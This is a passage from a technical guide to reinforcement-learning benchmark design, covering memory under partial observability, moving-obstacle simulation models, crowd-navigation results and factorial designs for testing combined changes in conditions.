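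The tasks make different demands on memory. In T-Maze, the agent learns at the start which way to turn at the end of a corridor and has to remember the direction until it gets there. In RockSample, a rover has to collect good rocks and avoid bad ones, using a sensor that is always right at zero distance but only 75% reliable at the maximum distance. In the mazes, the agent sees only the 2 × 3 squares in front of it. In Crafter, a survival game, POBAX hides the player's inventory. The walking robots that receive only velocities have to keep track of their positions by adding up movements over time, which is harder than estimating a velocity from two positions.

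#### A floor and a ceiling

Tao and colleagues call a task memory-improvable if agents with more information about the state score higher than agents with less, with other factors roughly equal. In their version of Battleship, one player searches for hidden ships. An agent that observes only whether its last shot hit gives the baseline score. An agent that sees a grid of all its earlier hits and misses effectively has perfect memory, so its score is the highest that a good memory method could reach. Revealing the ships would raise the score further, but memory could not match that score because the agent has never observed where the ships are.

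With J for the average score, a tester can express a memory method's result as

share of the gap closed = (J_memory − J_floor) / (J_ceiling − J_floor).

If the floor is 40, the ceiling is 80 and the memory method scores 70, memory has closed 75% of the gap. If the floor and ceiling are almost equal, the task is a poor test of memory, and small random differences in the scores can make that percentage very large or negative.

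#### What the memory methods achieved

Tao and colleagues tested three memory methods, all based on PPO. The first used a recurrent network, which updates a stored summary at each step. The second, λ-discrepancy, also trained two estimates of future reward and penalised disagreement between them. The third used Transformer-XL, a network that uses a window of earlier steps. They tuned each method on a few seeds, then ran the chosen settings on 30.

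All three methods scored above the memoryless floor and below the ceiling on the benchmark's tasks. This is good evidence that memory can help with several kinds of hidden information and that there is still room for improvement. The team chose tasks that had a gap between floor and ceiling, so the results don't show that most partially observable tasks would benefit from memory. They also left out a third maze that was too difficult for all three methods, partly because the agent rarely found the goal.

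Their preliminary tests show why a benchmark needs a ceiling. On walking tasks, recurrent agents with some readings removed often did better than memoryless agents that received the full state. This happened with Ant and Walker when the recurrent agents received only positions. The memoryless agents already had the hidden information, so the recurrent network must have done more than recover it, perhaps by making learning easier. Wider networks and more parallel simulations also raised scores, so Tao and colleagues recommend fixing these settings for each task.

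POBAX doesn't remove this problem entirely. For RockSample and the velocity-only robots, the ceiling agent uses a recurrent network because it learned better that way, while the floor agent has no memory, so part of the gap may come from the network. For the image tasks, the floor agent learns from 3,072 pixel values and the ceiling agent from 18 or 27 state readings, so the gap also includes how hard it is to learn to interpret images.

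A cleaner comparison uses four runs, with a network with memory and one without each trained on both the partial and the full observations. If memory raises the score equally in both conditions, the gain probably does not come from recovering information missing from the partial observations. Hart and colleagues ran these combinations. In their two-obstacle task, LSTM-TD3 learned faster and more steadily than the other methods, even when all of them received the velocities.

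#### Checking whether a policy uses its memory

*μVLA* (2026) describes a more direct way to check whether a robot-arm policy needs its memory. One test replaces the memory with random noise before every step, and another freezes it at its first value. If success does not fall in either test, the policy can do the task without its memory. Freezing should reduce success most in tasks where the memory has to keep changing, such as intercepting a moving object.

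A tester can also hide more information in each successive test and see whether the benefit of memory grows. In *Remember what you did?* (2026), a memory method for robot arms trained from demonstrations had a larger lead on tasks that hid more information. It was 4 percentage points behind a standard method on a door-opening task that required little memory.

These policies were tested on the same tasks they were trained on. Hausknecht and Stone (2015) tested zero-shot transfer in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* by training agents on normal versions of nine video games and then testing them with randomly missing frames. All the agents did worse, but those with memory kept more of their original score at every level of missing frames. Memory can therefore give some protection even if no frames were missing in training.

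### Generalisation as a partially observed problem

Hiding the floor's friction from the car makes its task partially observable. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue that new conditions also make a task partially observable, even when the policy observes the complete state, because limited training leaves uncertainty about how those conditions work. A car trained on floors with friction between 0.6 and 1.0 could receive the exact value 0.2 as an input and still have no experience of how far it would slide.

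They illustrate this with a robot that feeds the otters in different zoos. It can find the otters by reading a map that shows their enclosure or by looking through windows, and looking through windows works 95% of the time in every zoo. In training it can learn to read every map perfectly, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours the map. But if it misreads more than 5% of new maps, looking through the windows is the better strategy in new zoos, even though it was worse in every training zoo.

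The formal argument starts from the training data, D. Many different MDPs could have produced it, and P(M | D) is the probability of each candidate M given that data. At the start of a test episode, one candidate is the true one, and it stays fixed until the end. The policy observes the state s but not M, so the full state is the pair (M, s) and the problem is a POMDP. Ghosh and colleagues call it the epistemic POMDP, since what it hides is a gap in knowledge. A policy's expected test score is

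J(π) = average of J_M(π) over P(M | D),

where J_M(π) is its score in candidate M. This holds if the probabilities assigned before training were appropriate. The best policy for the test is the one that maximises this average, and it may differ from the best policy in every individual candidate.

#### What follows for policies with and without memory

Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea on a guessing game. An agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and guesses what it is until it is right or has made 20 guesses, losing a point for each wrong guess. Suppose that, given the training data, a new picture has an 80% chance of showing a shirt and a 20% chance of showing a coat.

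| Policy | Expected wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| No memory, always guesses "shirt" | 4.0 |
| No memory, guesses "shirt" 67% of the time and "coat" 33% | 0.8 |
| With memory, guesses "shirt" and then "coat" | 0.2 |

The policy that always guesses "shirt" makes 20 mistakes whenever the picture shows a coat. The 67% and 33% come from the formula for the best memoryless policy in this game, which makes each guess with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right. In the experiment, standard training produced a policy that repeated its wrong guesses. Two other versions, one that guessed at random after a mistake and one that worked through the remaining options, did equally well in training but better on new pictures.

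In general, the best policy for new conditions uses memory, and the best memoryless policy may need to act at random. Random actions can free a memoryless car that keeps driving into the same obstacle, but they are dangerous beside a forbidden zone. A benchmark may lower the scores of memoryless policies if it switches off their randomness for testing.

An action that is best in nearly every candidate can still be a bad choice. Suppose an action earns 1 point per step in 99% of the candidates and loses 200 in the other 1%. A policy that always takes this action loses about 1 point per step on average, twice as much as one that chooses at random between it and doing nothing. The best choice can even be an action that isn't the best in any candidate. If one of two short routes leads through a forbidden zone and the car can't tell which, a longer third route may be the best choice, even though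 the safe short route is quicker in every candidate.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that adding a standard amount of randomness can fail badly, because the right amount depends on how uncertain the agent is in each situation. Their method, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises them for differing from a combined policy. They tested it on four video games that earlier work had found hard to generalise in, using 200 training levels per game and five seeds. In testing, LEEP scored higher than PPO in three games and about the same in the fourth. In a maze game with only 50 training levels, PPO finished with a lower test score than the untrained policy, a decline that LEEP avoided.

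These results support training that accounts for uncertainty, but they do not show how much memory would help, because the theory behind LEEP uses memoryless policies. The proofs show that ordinary training can fail badly, but not how often it does. The uncertainty does no harm if one policy is best in every candidate environment. A benchmark of adaptation through memory should vary the conditions in training as well as in testing, because a policy trained on a single floor gains nothing by learning to test its brakes.

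### Hiding observations during training

Islam and Huber (2026), in *Dynamics-Aligned Representation Learning under Induced Partial Observability*, hid parts of the camera image during training and showed the whole image during testing. Their agent learns a world model, as QWM does, but plans by comparing the outcomes that the model predicts for different sequences of actions. During training, the model can use each new image to correct its estimate of the state, but during planning it has to predict accurately without future images. Islam and Huber hid pixels to make the model depend more on prediction.

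At each training step, the program draws a visibility level between 0 and 1 and uses it as the probability of keeping each small patch of the image. The model also receives the mask, which distinguishes hidden patches from black ones. The model learns to reconstruct only the visible pixels.

Islam and Huber compared training on images with hidden patches to training on full images in four simulated control tasks, using five seeds. Agents trained with hidden patches learned faster and reached higher final scores on Cheetah Run, Reacher Easy and Walker Walk. On Cartpole Swingup, the two methods performed about equally, perhaps because the pole sometimes leaves the camera's view anyway. The size of the patches made little difference. Visibility levels that varied widely around one half worked better than levels that were mostly low or mostly high.

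The results support only the claim that random masking can improve planning with one type of learned model on simple tasks where the image shows almost everything. The tests used the same robots and physics as training and hid no part of the image, so they don't show whether the method helps under new conditions or when the camera is blocked. Islam and Huber did not train a separate policy because they wanted to attribute any gains to the model. They leave combining the model with a policy, and testing in more complex environments, to future work. A benchmark could extend their experiment by testing each trained model on full and partly hidden images, under both familiar and changed physics.

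## Make the obstacles move

A moving obstacle can hit a robot that is standing still. Collision rates therefore depend on both the policy and how the designer programmed the obstacles, so two benchmarks with "dynamic obstacles" may be very different problems.

### What the designer has to set

| Setting | What it changes for the robot |
|---|---|
| Number of obstacles and size of the arena | How often an obstacle crosses the robot's path |
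| Size of each obstacle | How wide a detour it requires and how much it hides |
| Speed | How much warning the robot gets |
| Motion model | How well past positions predict the next ones |
| Randomness | How soon a good prediction goes out of date |
| Reaction to the robot | Whether the obstacle helps to avoid a collision |

The first three settings interact. Suppose N obstacles of radius r_o move at speed v in random directions across an arena of area A. The average number that reach a stationary robot of radius r each second is

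encounter rate = (N / A) · v · 2(r + r_o).

With ten obstacles of radius 0.5 m moving at 1 m/s in a 20 × 20 m arena, a robot of radius 0.25 m encounters an obstacle about every 27 seconds. Doubling either the number of obstacles or their speed doubles this rate. Doubling the speed also halves the robot's warning time, so a speed sweep makes the task harder in two ways.

Random changes in obstacle motion should be specified with their own numbers. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Navigation in Crowded Environments for Quadruped Robots*, trained a four-legged robot among cylinders that move in straight lines and bounce off the walls. At the hardest training level, each cylinder has a 45% chance of changing its motion every 100 simulation steps. In 90% of these changes it speeds up or slows down, and in the rest it stops for a while.

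### Three motion models

**Constant velocity** is the simplest model. At each time step of length Δt, the simulator adds v·Δt to the obstacle's position. The designer also needs a rule for the edge of the arena, where the obstacle can bounce or reappear on the other side. Two exact position readings are enough to predict the path until the obstacle next reaches an edge.

Some training methods also assume that obstacles move at constant velocity. *DODGER* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026), for example, guides a humanoid's navigation policy with a safety rule that makes this assumption. A test in which every obstacle moves at constant velocity can't show how such a policy performs when an obstacle turns.

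**The social force model**, which Helbing and Molnár published in 1995, treats a pedestrian as if pulled towards a goal and pushed away by neighbours. In a simple version, the simulator repeats four steps:

1. It computes the pull, (desired velocity − current velocity) / τ, where τ sets how quickly the pedestrian returns to the desired velocity.
2. It computes a push away from each neighbour, such as a·e^(−d/b), where d is the gap between them and a and b set the push's strength and reach.
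3. It adds the pull and the pushes and multiplies by Δt to get the change in velocity.
4. It moves the pedestrian at the new velocity.

With a = 2 m/s² and b = 0.5 m, the push is 0.27 m/s² at a gap of 1 m and 1.2 m/s² at 0.25 m. The pedestrian makes way for the robot only if the designer counts the robot as a neighbour.

**Reciprocal avoidance** works with velocities instead of forces. It starts from the velocity obstacle, the set of velocities that would lead to a collision. Wu and colleagues construct this set for a robot and one round obstacle as follows:

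1. Shrink the robot to a point and add its radius to the obstacle's.
2. Find every relative velocity that would carry the point into the enlarged circle. Together these form a cone.
3. Remove those that would take longer than a chosen time to cause a collision.
4. Add the obstacle's own velocity to convert relative velocities into robot velocities.

With several obstacles, the robot has to choose a velocity outside all their sets, and a simple planner picks the one closest to the velocity it would otherwise choose. In reciprocal methods such as RVO (reciprocal velocity obstacles) and ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance), each party makes part of the necessary change in velocity and relies on the other to make the rest.

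Suppose the car and a pedestrian approach head-on at 1 m/s each, with their centres 4 m apart and radii that add up to 0.8 m. To pass without touching, they need a relative sideways speed of about 0.41 m/s. If they split this equally, each moves sideways at about 0.2 m/s, in opposite directions. If the pedestrian ignores the car and the car moves sideways at only 0.2 m/s, their centres come within about 0.4 m of each other and they collide.

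### Obstacles that make way

A policy trained among reciprocal pedestrians, who share the task of avoiding collisions, can learn to do only its half, and a test with the same pedestrians would not reveal the problem. In the extreme case, a policy that drives straight at its goal looks safe because the pedestrians step aside.

Wu and colleagues trained with obstacles that ignored the robot and tested with RVO crowds in which a fixed share of the obstacles reacted to the robot. They avoided training on RVO crowds because these are slow to simulate, jam and block the way, and slow down near others, which gives the robot less practice at fast encounters.

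The table shows success rates for their policy, VOP-Nav, averaged over eight seeds, and for a planner that uses ORCA's rules. The planner receives the true position and velocity of every obstacle and takes full responsibility for avoiding them.

| World | Moving obstacles | Share that react to the robot | Floor area | VOP-Nav | ORCA planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 8 | 0% | 50 m² | 77.5% | 35.1% |
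| Forest | 6 | 20% | 80 m² | 95.2% | 85.1% |
| Office | 8 | 40% | 100 m² | 72.7% | 47.6% |
| Square | 20 | 60% | 80 m² | 82.7% | 76.9% |
| Slow | 8 | 20% | 100 m² | 92.8% | 66.7% |

VOP-Nav did better in three of the four unfamiliar worlds than in training, which gives it a negative generalisation gap there. The ORCA planner also scored higher in all four, although it never trained in any of these worlds. Its higher scores can't be due to generalisation, so the test worlds must have been easier for it, which helps to explain VOP-Nav's result.

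Part of the reason is that Wu and colleagues raised the time limit from 10 seconds in training to 15 in the tests. But when they gave the planner 20 seconds in the training world, it still succeeded only 59.9% of the time, compared with 76.9% in Square with 15 seconds. The remaining difference could come from the larger floor, the lack of static obstacles in Square or the obstacles that make way. To isolate the effect of obstacles making way, a tester could run Square with 0%, 60% and 100% of the crowd reacting and change nothing else. The 0% result is the most useful for safety, because some people will be looking at their phones and won't react to the robot.

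### Freezing

In a dense crowd, every velocity the robot could choose may lie inside some velocity obstacle. A planner that accepts only safe velocities then stops, and may stay stopped even though people would have made room if it had edged forward, which is known as the freezing robot problem. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal, 2026) measures freezing as the share of time steps in which the robot's speed is below a low threshold. This measure also counts sensible waiting, so it needs to be reported with the timeout rate.

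Freezing can make a robot look safer than it is. In Wu and colleagues' training world, the ORCA planner timed out in 50.8% of episodes and collided in 14.1%. Doubling the time limit cut timeouts to 17.4% but raised collisions to 22.7%, because some of the stuck robots reached their goals while others were hit while still in the crowd. A short time limit therefore lowers the collision rate of a robot that freezes, so comparisons of collision rates need equal time limits.

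### DynaBARN: obstacles with different paths and speeds

Early test worlds often gave all their obstacles the same kind of motion. Nair, Jiang and colleagues point out in *DynaBARN* (2022) that every obstacle in Arena-Bench, a suite for testing navigation methods on several robots, moved at 0.3 m/s, and that the moving pedestrians in another simulator all walked at 1.4 m/s. A real pavement may have slow walkers and swerving scooters at the same time.

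DynaBARN generates a path for each obstacle by drawing a polynomial curve through random points in a 20 × 20 m arena. A first-order curve is a straight line, and higher orders bend more. The program places waypoints about every metre along the curve and samples a new speed for each stretch between them. The obstacles are cylinders of radius 0.5 m and never react to the robot.

| | Easy motion | Hard motion |
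|---|---|---|
| Order of the curve | 1–2 | 3–4 |
| Average speed | 0.5–1.0 m/s | 1.0–2.0 m/s |
| Typical variation in speed | 0.01–0.1 m/s | 0.1–0.2 m/s |

Easy worlds have few obstacles with easy motion, hard worlds have many obstacles with hard motion, and medium worlds have either many obstacles with easy motion or a few with hard motion. An average over medium worlds can therefore hide whether a robot has trouble with crowds or with erratic motion.

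Nair and colleagues generated 300 worlds and ran their comparison on 60, with 20 at each level. The project page for *DynaBARN* also offers 60 worlds. The robot was a Jackal, a wheeled machine about half a metre long with a top speed of 2 m/s. They compared four methods, with ten runs per world:

- the dynamic window approach (DWA), a hand-written planner that chooses among the velocities the robot can reach in the next instant;
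- timed elastic band (TEB), a hand-written planner that repeatedly bends a timed path away from obstacles;
- a TD3 policy for each difficulty level;
- behaviour cloning, which imitates 120 drives by people, half of them in static worlds.

TD3 had the best overall success rate, although DWA was slightly better in the easy worlds. In the hard worlds, DWA succeeded about 17% of the time and TEB almost never. Behaviour cloning came last at every level.

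Nair and colleagues tested each TD3 policy in the same 20 worlds where it had trained for 20 million steps, so TD3's lead is not evidence of generalisation. They also reported only success rates, so a robot that waited too long counts the same as one that hit something.

#### New DynaBARN worlds in 2025

*Learning from Hallucinating Critical Points for Navigation in Dynamic Environments* (Ghani, Lee and Xiao, 2025) generated 60 new worlds with similar settings. Easy worlds had 5 to 10 obstacles moving at 0.5–1.0 m/s, and hard ones had 10 to 20 at 1.0–2.0 m/s. Half of the medium worlds had twice as many obstacles as the easy ones, and the other half had obstacles moving twice as fast. By the encounter formula, both kinds of medium world have about twice the encounter rate of an easy world, and a hard world has four times the rate. But faster obstacles give less warning, so the two kinds of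 medium world may not be equally difficult.

Two learned planners succeeded in 37 (30.83%) and 27 (22.5%) of 120 trials each. Both learned by imitating paths in artificial scenes, not by reinforcement learning. A program built each scene by taking a path the robot had already driven and adding obstacles that would have made that path a good choice.

The planner with the higher score had trained on more varied obstacles, covering 62% of the combinations of distance, direction, speed and heading that Ghani and colleagues counted, compared with 11% for the other planner. But it did worse in the hard worlds. Ghani and colleagues suggest that it struggled with several obstacles at once because only a few obstacles in each training scene affected the path. The difference was ten trials, so chance could also explain it.

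These results show that the worlds were difficult for two imitation-based planners, but they provide little evidence about what reinforcement learning could achieve there. The figures also can't be compared directly with those from 2022, because the worlds are different.

### Memory, safety and variety in an earlier navigation study

In *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Autonomous Navigation*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) had a Jackal robot follow a 10 m course through static obstacles, moving boxes or moving walls. They kept 50 worlds of each type out of training for use in testing, and checked that each world was solvable on its own.

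Xu and colleagues list the settings for the two types of world with moving obstacles on their project page. In each box world, 10 to 15 boxes with sides of 0.1 to 0.5 m cross a 13.5 m field at constant speeds of 1 to 1.5 m/s. In each wall world, two long walls move in opposite directions across the robot's route, and the robot can pass only while they are moving apart.

Xu and colleagues trained separate TD3 policies for each type of world, with and without memory, and averaged three runs.

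| Test worlds | No memory | Best policy with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 65% | 68% |
| Moving boxes | 50% | 52% |
| Moving walls | 67% | 82% |

Memory made a clear difference only with the walls. One scan shows where the walls are but not whether they are moving apart, and a robot that guesses wrong may not have time to back out. With the boxes, the policy without memory dodged whatever came close, which worked about as well as anticipating it. Hart and colleagues' results in the previous section were similar, with memory helping at a single moving gap but not among 12 scattered obstacles. A benchmark made only of small, random obstacles may therefore be a poor test of whether a policy can use information about motion.

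The type of network and the length of the history also mattered. A recurrent network that received the last four observations did best with the walls. A transformer with the same history did best in the other two types of world but averaged only 33% success with the walls, and its runs varied widely. Extending the transformer's history from four observations to eight cut its success in static worlds from 68% to 46%.

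#### Safety methods and more training worlds

Xu and colleagues tested safety methods only in static worlds. One was a Lagrangian method, which separates the penalty for collisions from the reward for progress and combines them with a weight. It raised success in unfamiliar worlds from 65% to 74%, although policies trained with and without it both scored about 80% in training. They suggest that the safety constraint reduces overfitting to the training worlds. They chose the weight by search and kept it fixed during training, so the gain may also come from a better-tuned collision penalty.

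They also measured survival time, the average length of failed episodes. The Lagrangian method raised it from 8.0 to 16.2 seconds. A method that planned with a learned model reached 55.7 seconds, but its successful runs took three times as long as the baseline's. Failed episodes include those that reach the 80-second limit, so a slow or stuck robot can score well. The collision rate would have been a clearer measure.

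Training on more worlds also helped. Success in unfamiliar static worlds rose from 43% with 5 training worlds to 74% with 250, while success in familiar worlds stayed near 80%, leaving a gap of about five points. The experiment used only static worlds, so it does not show how many moving scenes a policy needs.

### An underwater grid of number and speed

A more recent test separates the number of obstacles from their speed. In *Unified Planning–Learning Framework for Robust UUV Navigation Under Partial Observability*, Deowan and Kelasidi (2026) simulated an underwater robot in a pool-like maze. A hand-written planner chooses the route, and a PPO policy steers along it and avoids nearby obstacles. The moving obstacles follow preset paths.

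Their grid combines 4, 8 or 12 static obstacles with 0, 3, 6, 9 or 15 moving ones, at six speeds from 0.2 to 3.0 m/s. That makes 90 conditions, but the speed setting has no effect in the 18 without moving obstacles.

With up to 8 static obstacles, up to 9 moving ones and speeds up to 1.5 m/s, the robot succeeded in 82.8% of episodes on average and collided in 1.1%, so most of its failures were timeouts or other failures to finish. It had no collisions in 38 of these 40 conditions, though 10 of the 40 had no moving obstacles. With three or fewer moving obstacles, the collision rate averaged under 0.4% across all speeds and amounts of static clutter.

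Results got much worse mainly when the static clutter, the number of moving obstacles and their speed were all at or near their maximum. Deowan and Kelasidi point out that the fastest obstacles move at 3.0 m/s and the robot at no more than 0.6 m/s, which leaves the robot little time to react. A short calculation can show whether that speed difference alone makes the task impossible.

#### A feasibility check

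The robot can't outrun an obstacle that is five times faster, but it may be able to step aside. Suppose it stops moving forward and has to move a distance w sideways at speed v_r to clear an obstacle that approaches at v_o. If t_delay is the time it needs to notice the obstacle and get moving, and t_margin is the safety margin in seconds, it must detect the obstacle at a distance of at least

R = v_o · (w / v_r + t_delay + t_margin).

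The underwater benchmark ends an episode as a collision if the predicted time to impact falls below 0.18 seconds, so t_margin = 0.18. If the robot has to move 0.9 m and takes half a second to react, it needs 0.9 / 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.18 = 2.18 seconds.

| Obstacle speed | Distance at which the robot must detect it | Time to reach the robot from 12 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m/s | 1.3 m | 20 s |
| 1.5 m/s | 3.3 m | 8 s |
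| 3.0 m/s | 6.5 m | 4 s |

The robot's sonar has a range of 12 m and its depth camera 10 m. Under these assumptions, the robot can avoid a single obstacle moving at 3.0 m/s if it detects it at full range. This fits the low collision rate with three or fewer moving obstacles. The speed difference determines whether the robot collides when a static obstacle hides the moving one until it is 5 m away, or when a second moving obstacle blocks the space the robot needs. Both are more likely in the crowded corner of the grid.

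A designer can use the formula before training to choose speeds. After training, if the simulator has recorded how far away each obstacle was when it first came into view, the tester can use the formula to separate collisions that the robot had time to avoid from those it did not. The number of control steps before impact also matters. Xu and colleagues cap the LiDAR's range at 5 m and send five commands per second, so a robot driving at 1 m/s towards a box that approaches at 1.5 m/s has two seconds, or ten commands, from when it detects the box to when they collide.

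A scene can pass this check and still be unsolvable, because the formula considers one obstacle at a time. A planner that knows every obstacle's true position can provide a second check. If the planner succeeds, the scene is solvable for a robot with that information. The scene may still be solvable if the planner fails, because planners like ORCA can freeze where a better controller would get through.

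### Crowds denser than in training

Zhang and colleagues trained policies with 11 to 16 simulated pedestrians in a 3 × 3 m arena, then tested how well the policies extrapolated to larger crowds of up to 21, or 2.3 per square metre. They report "safe success", the share of episodes in which the robot reaches its goal without touching anyone. Each result below is based on 500 episodes.

| Method | 11 pedestrians | 15 pedestrians | 17 pedestrians | 21 pedestrians |
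|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSS-Social, their policy | 96.2% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 86.4% |
| LSTM-RL, a policy with memory | 91.2% | 85.8% | 83.6% | 74.8% |
| SARL, an earlier learned method | 47.0% | 34.0% | 28.0% | 9.8% |
| ORCA | 95.2% | 92.8% | 87.8% | 74.8% |
| Social force | 42.6% | 40.6% | 36.4% | 29.0% |

PSS-Social kept most of its performance in the densest crowd. It reached its goal in more than 98% of episodes at every density, so an ordinary success rate would not have shown the episodes in which it bumped into someone on the way. ORCA and the social force controller received everyone's true position and velocity, but ORCA froze more often as the crowd grew.

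Much of the advantage over SARL probably comes from how PSS-Social encodes the crowd. The policy's input has a fixed number of slots for pedestrians, sorted from nearest to farthest, and the program limits how many it fills even when more people are present. When Zhang and colleagues removed this limit, safe success stayed at 94.8% with 15 pedestrians but fell to 25.4% with 17 and 2.0% with 21.

This collapse came mostly from how the inputs were rescaled, not from the difficulty of the crowd. Training used at most 16 pedestrians, so the seventeenth input slot always held the same filler value. When a seventeenth pedestrian put a real value there for the first time, the program that rescales the inputs had no useful data on how that slot varies. A sudden drop in performance just beyond the training density is therefore a reason to check the input format before blaming the policy's ability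 to avoid people.

PSS-Social also uses an extra reward for keeping its distance, which is weighted less as the crowd around the robot gets denser. Without this reward, the same policy network and inputs achieved 79.6% with 21 pedestrians, while the full method achieved 86.4%. With 15 pedestrians, the version without the reward did slightly better, so a test inside the training range would have shown no benefit from adding it.

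#### Density compared with shape and size

Density also had the largest effect in a test with static obstacles. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, used an automated research system to train navigation policies for a simulated Go1 quadruped. The policies were trained among cylinders at a density of 0.04 per square metre and tested at densities from 0.01 to 0.16. At the highest density, success fell by tens of percentage points. In preliminary tests, changing obstacle shape, obstacle size or room size lowered success by less than ten points.

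This is a good reason to include density in a sweep, but not to leave out size. The highest density was four times the training value, and a different range of sizes could have changed the ranking. In Hao's robot-arm test, wider pillars made most attempts fail. Size may also matter more when obstacles move, because the robot has to move farther sideways to avoid a larger obstacle before it arrives.

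## Change several factors in one benchmark

Many of the tests described so far change only one factor at a time, but a warehouse can have a wet floor and moving people at the same time. A one-factor-at-a-time design starts from a reference condition, changes one factor, and resets it before changing the next. A crossed, or factorial, design runs every combination of the chosen values. It needs more runs, but it can show whether two changes together do more harm than their separate effects would suggest.

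### A failure that one-factor-at-a-time tests miss

If the car drives towards the green zone at 1 m/s and locks its wheels, it skids to a stop in 0.13 seconds on a dry floor with a friction coefficient of 0.8, and in 0.51 seconds on a wet floor with a coefficient of 0.2. If the zone also drifts towards the car at 0.5 m/s, the car has to brake earlier to allow for the distance the zone covers during the skid. The table gives the distance from the zone at which the car has to start braking.

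| | Still zone | Approaching zone |
|---|---|---|
| Dry floor | 6.4 cm | 13 cm |
| Wet floor | 25 cm | 51 cm |

A policy that always brakes 30 cm from the zone stops in time in three of these conditions. In the fourth, where the floor is wet and the zone is approaching, it stops too late and hits the zone every time. A one-factor-at-a-time sweep would test only the three conditions that the policy passes, so it would score 100% in each.

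An interaction is the part of the combined result that the separate effects do not predict. With s for the success rate,

interaction = s(both changes) − s(wet floor only) − s(moving zone only) + s(neither).

For this policy, the interaction is 0 − 100 − 100 + 100 = −100 percentage points. The interaction is zero when the combined loss equals the sum of the two separate losses, negative when it is larger, and positive when it is smaller.

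Whether the floor and the zone's movement interact depends on the scale. In the table of distances, the movement adds about 6 cm on the dry floor and 25 cm on the wet one, an interaction of 19 cm. But it doubles the distance on both floors, so a tester who compares ratios would find no interaction. A paper should therefore report all four distances and state which scale it uses.

Interactions between factors are harder to measure with success rates because a success rate cannot fall below zero. If each of two changes alone cuts success from 95% to 30%, adding the losses predicts a success rate of −35% for both together. Even a policy that failed every time under both changes would show a positive interaction of 35 points.

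### Measured interactions on a robot arm

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) measured how changes in test conditions interact to affect OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model that learned to control a robot arm from demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. The researchers varied the object arrangement, the background, the lighting, the camera position, the arm's starting pose and the image noise. They tested each change alone and in all 15 pairs, with 2,000 trials per condition.

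Their measure of interaction works with ratios. It is negative when

s(both) × s(neither) < s(A only) × s(B only).

If the model never failed in the unchanged scene, as the table assumes, this would mean that its success rate with both changes was lower than the product of its success rates with each change alone.

| Changes | First alone | Second alone | Product | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
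| Camera position and background | 57.3% | 85.8% | 49.1% | 37.7% |
| Camera position and starting pose | 57.3% | 39.1% | 22.4% | 19.1% |
| Object arrangement and lighting | 71.8% | 82.1% | 58.9% | 57.2% |

All 15 pairs fell below the product. The shortfall would be larger if the model sometimes failed in the unchanged scene, because the predicted rate would then be higher. Twelve of the pairs were statistically significant at the 5% level, and the other three all involved lighting. Running 15 tests makes false positives more likely, and only five pairs would pass a strict correction for that. The evidence is strongest for the combination of a moved camera and a new background.

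The conclusion from the second row also depends on the scale. The separate losses of 42.7 and 60.9 points add up to more than 100, so the model did better than predicted on the additive scale. It did worse than predicted on the ratio scale.

### How quickly the conditions multiply

With k factors at L values each, a one-factor-at-a-time design has 1 + k(L − 1) conditions and a fully crossed design has Lᵏ. When each factor has two values, a compromise is to test the reference condition, each factor changed alone, and each pair of factors changed together.

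| Factors | One at a time, two values | Singles and pairs, two values | Fully crossed, two values | Fully crossed, three values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 27 |
| 5 | 6 | 16 | 32 | 243 |
| 10 | 11 | 56 | 1,024 | 59,049 |

The underwater grid in the previous section had 90 conditions with only three factors. The compute needed for such a grid depends mainly on whether each condition requires new training. With five methods, five seeds and 32 conditions, a retraining sweep takes 800 training runs. A zero-shot transfer test takes 25, and the tester then runs each frozen policy in all 32 conditions. Crossing many factors therefore takes much less compute in a zero-shot test.

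A fractional design saves runs by leaving out some combinations. Suppose a tester studies a wet floor, moving zones and a short LiDAR range, but runs only four of the eight conditions: each change alone and all three together. The usual estimate of the wet floor's effect is the average of the two wet conditions minus the average of the two dry ones.

A tester using this estimate can blame the wrong factor. Suppose that success is normally 90%, that the wet floor has no effect, and that moving zones and a short range each lower success by 10 points alone but by 50 together. The four scores are then 90% for the wet floor, 80% for moving zones, 80% for the short range and 40% for all three. The estimated effect of the wet floor is (90 + 40)/2 − (80 + 80)/2 = −15 points, although its true effect is zero. The apparent loss comes from the interaction between the other two factors. A fractional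 design is useful for finding which factors to examine more closely, but a tester should test every combination of the important ones before drawing conclusions.

Testing all the factors at once has a similar weakness. In the combined tests by Chen and colleagues, both policies scored lower than under any single shift. Without tests of pairs of shifts, nobody can tell whether one bad combination caused the lower scores or the losses accumulated gradually.

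The simulator also has to keep everything else the same while the factors vary. In *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated hands play the piano, a tester can disturb the observations, actions, rewards, gravity, friction and starting position of the hands, separately or together, and set the size and frequency of each disturbance independently. The musical goal stays fixed. When the benchmark disturbs the observations, it doesn't change the notes and fingering that the policy is supposed to follow. Otherwise, a policy could score low because it had correctly followed altered notes.

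### SpecRLBench: tasks written as formulas

SpecRLBench, which Guo and colleagues released in April 2026, varies the task as well as the robot, its sensors and its surroundings. It writes each task in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about what happens over time. In the *Zone* world, where the running example comes from, one task is

¬(g ∨ y) U (m ∧ (¬g U b)).

The letters stand for the green, yellow, magenta and blue zones. The symbol ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and U means "until". The car must stay out of green and yellow until it enters magenta. It may then enter yellow, but must stay out of green until it enters blue. With two more symbols, F for "eventually" and G for "always", a designer can write tasks that never end, such as visiting blue and green again and again without ever entering yellow.

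A formula gives the test program an exact rule for deciding whether an episode succeeded or broke a safety requirement. The policy receives information about the formula along with its sensor readings, so one policy can attempt many tasks. A tester can change the task without changing the robot or retraining the policy.

The benchmark's 19 environment variants belong to three worlds. In *Letter*, an agent moves one square at a time on a grid where each of 12 letters appears in two random squares. *Zone* contains the wheeled and legged robots, and *Arm* contains robot arms that have to reach some coloured regions and avoid others. An episode lasts at most 75 steps in Letter and 1,000 in Zone.

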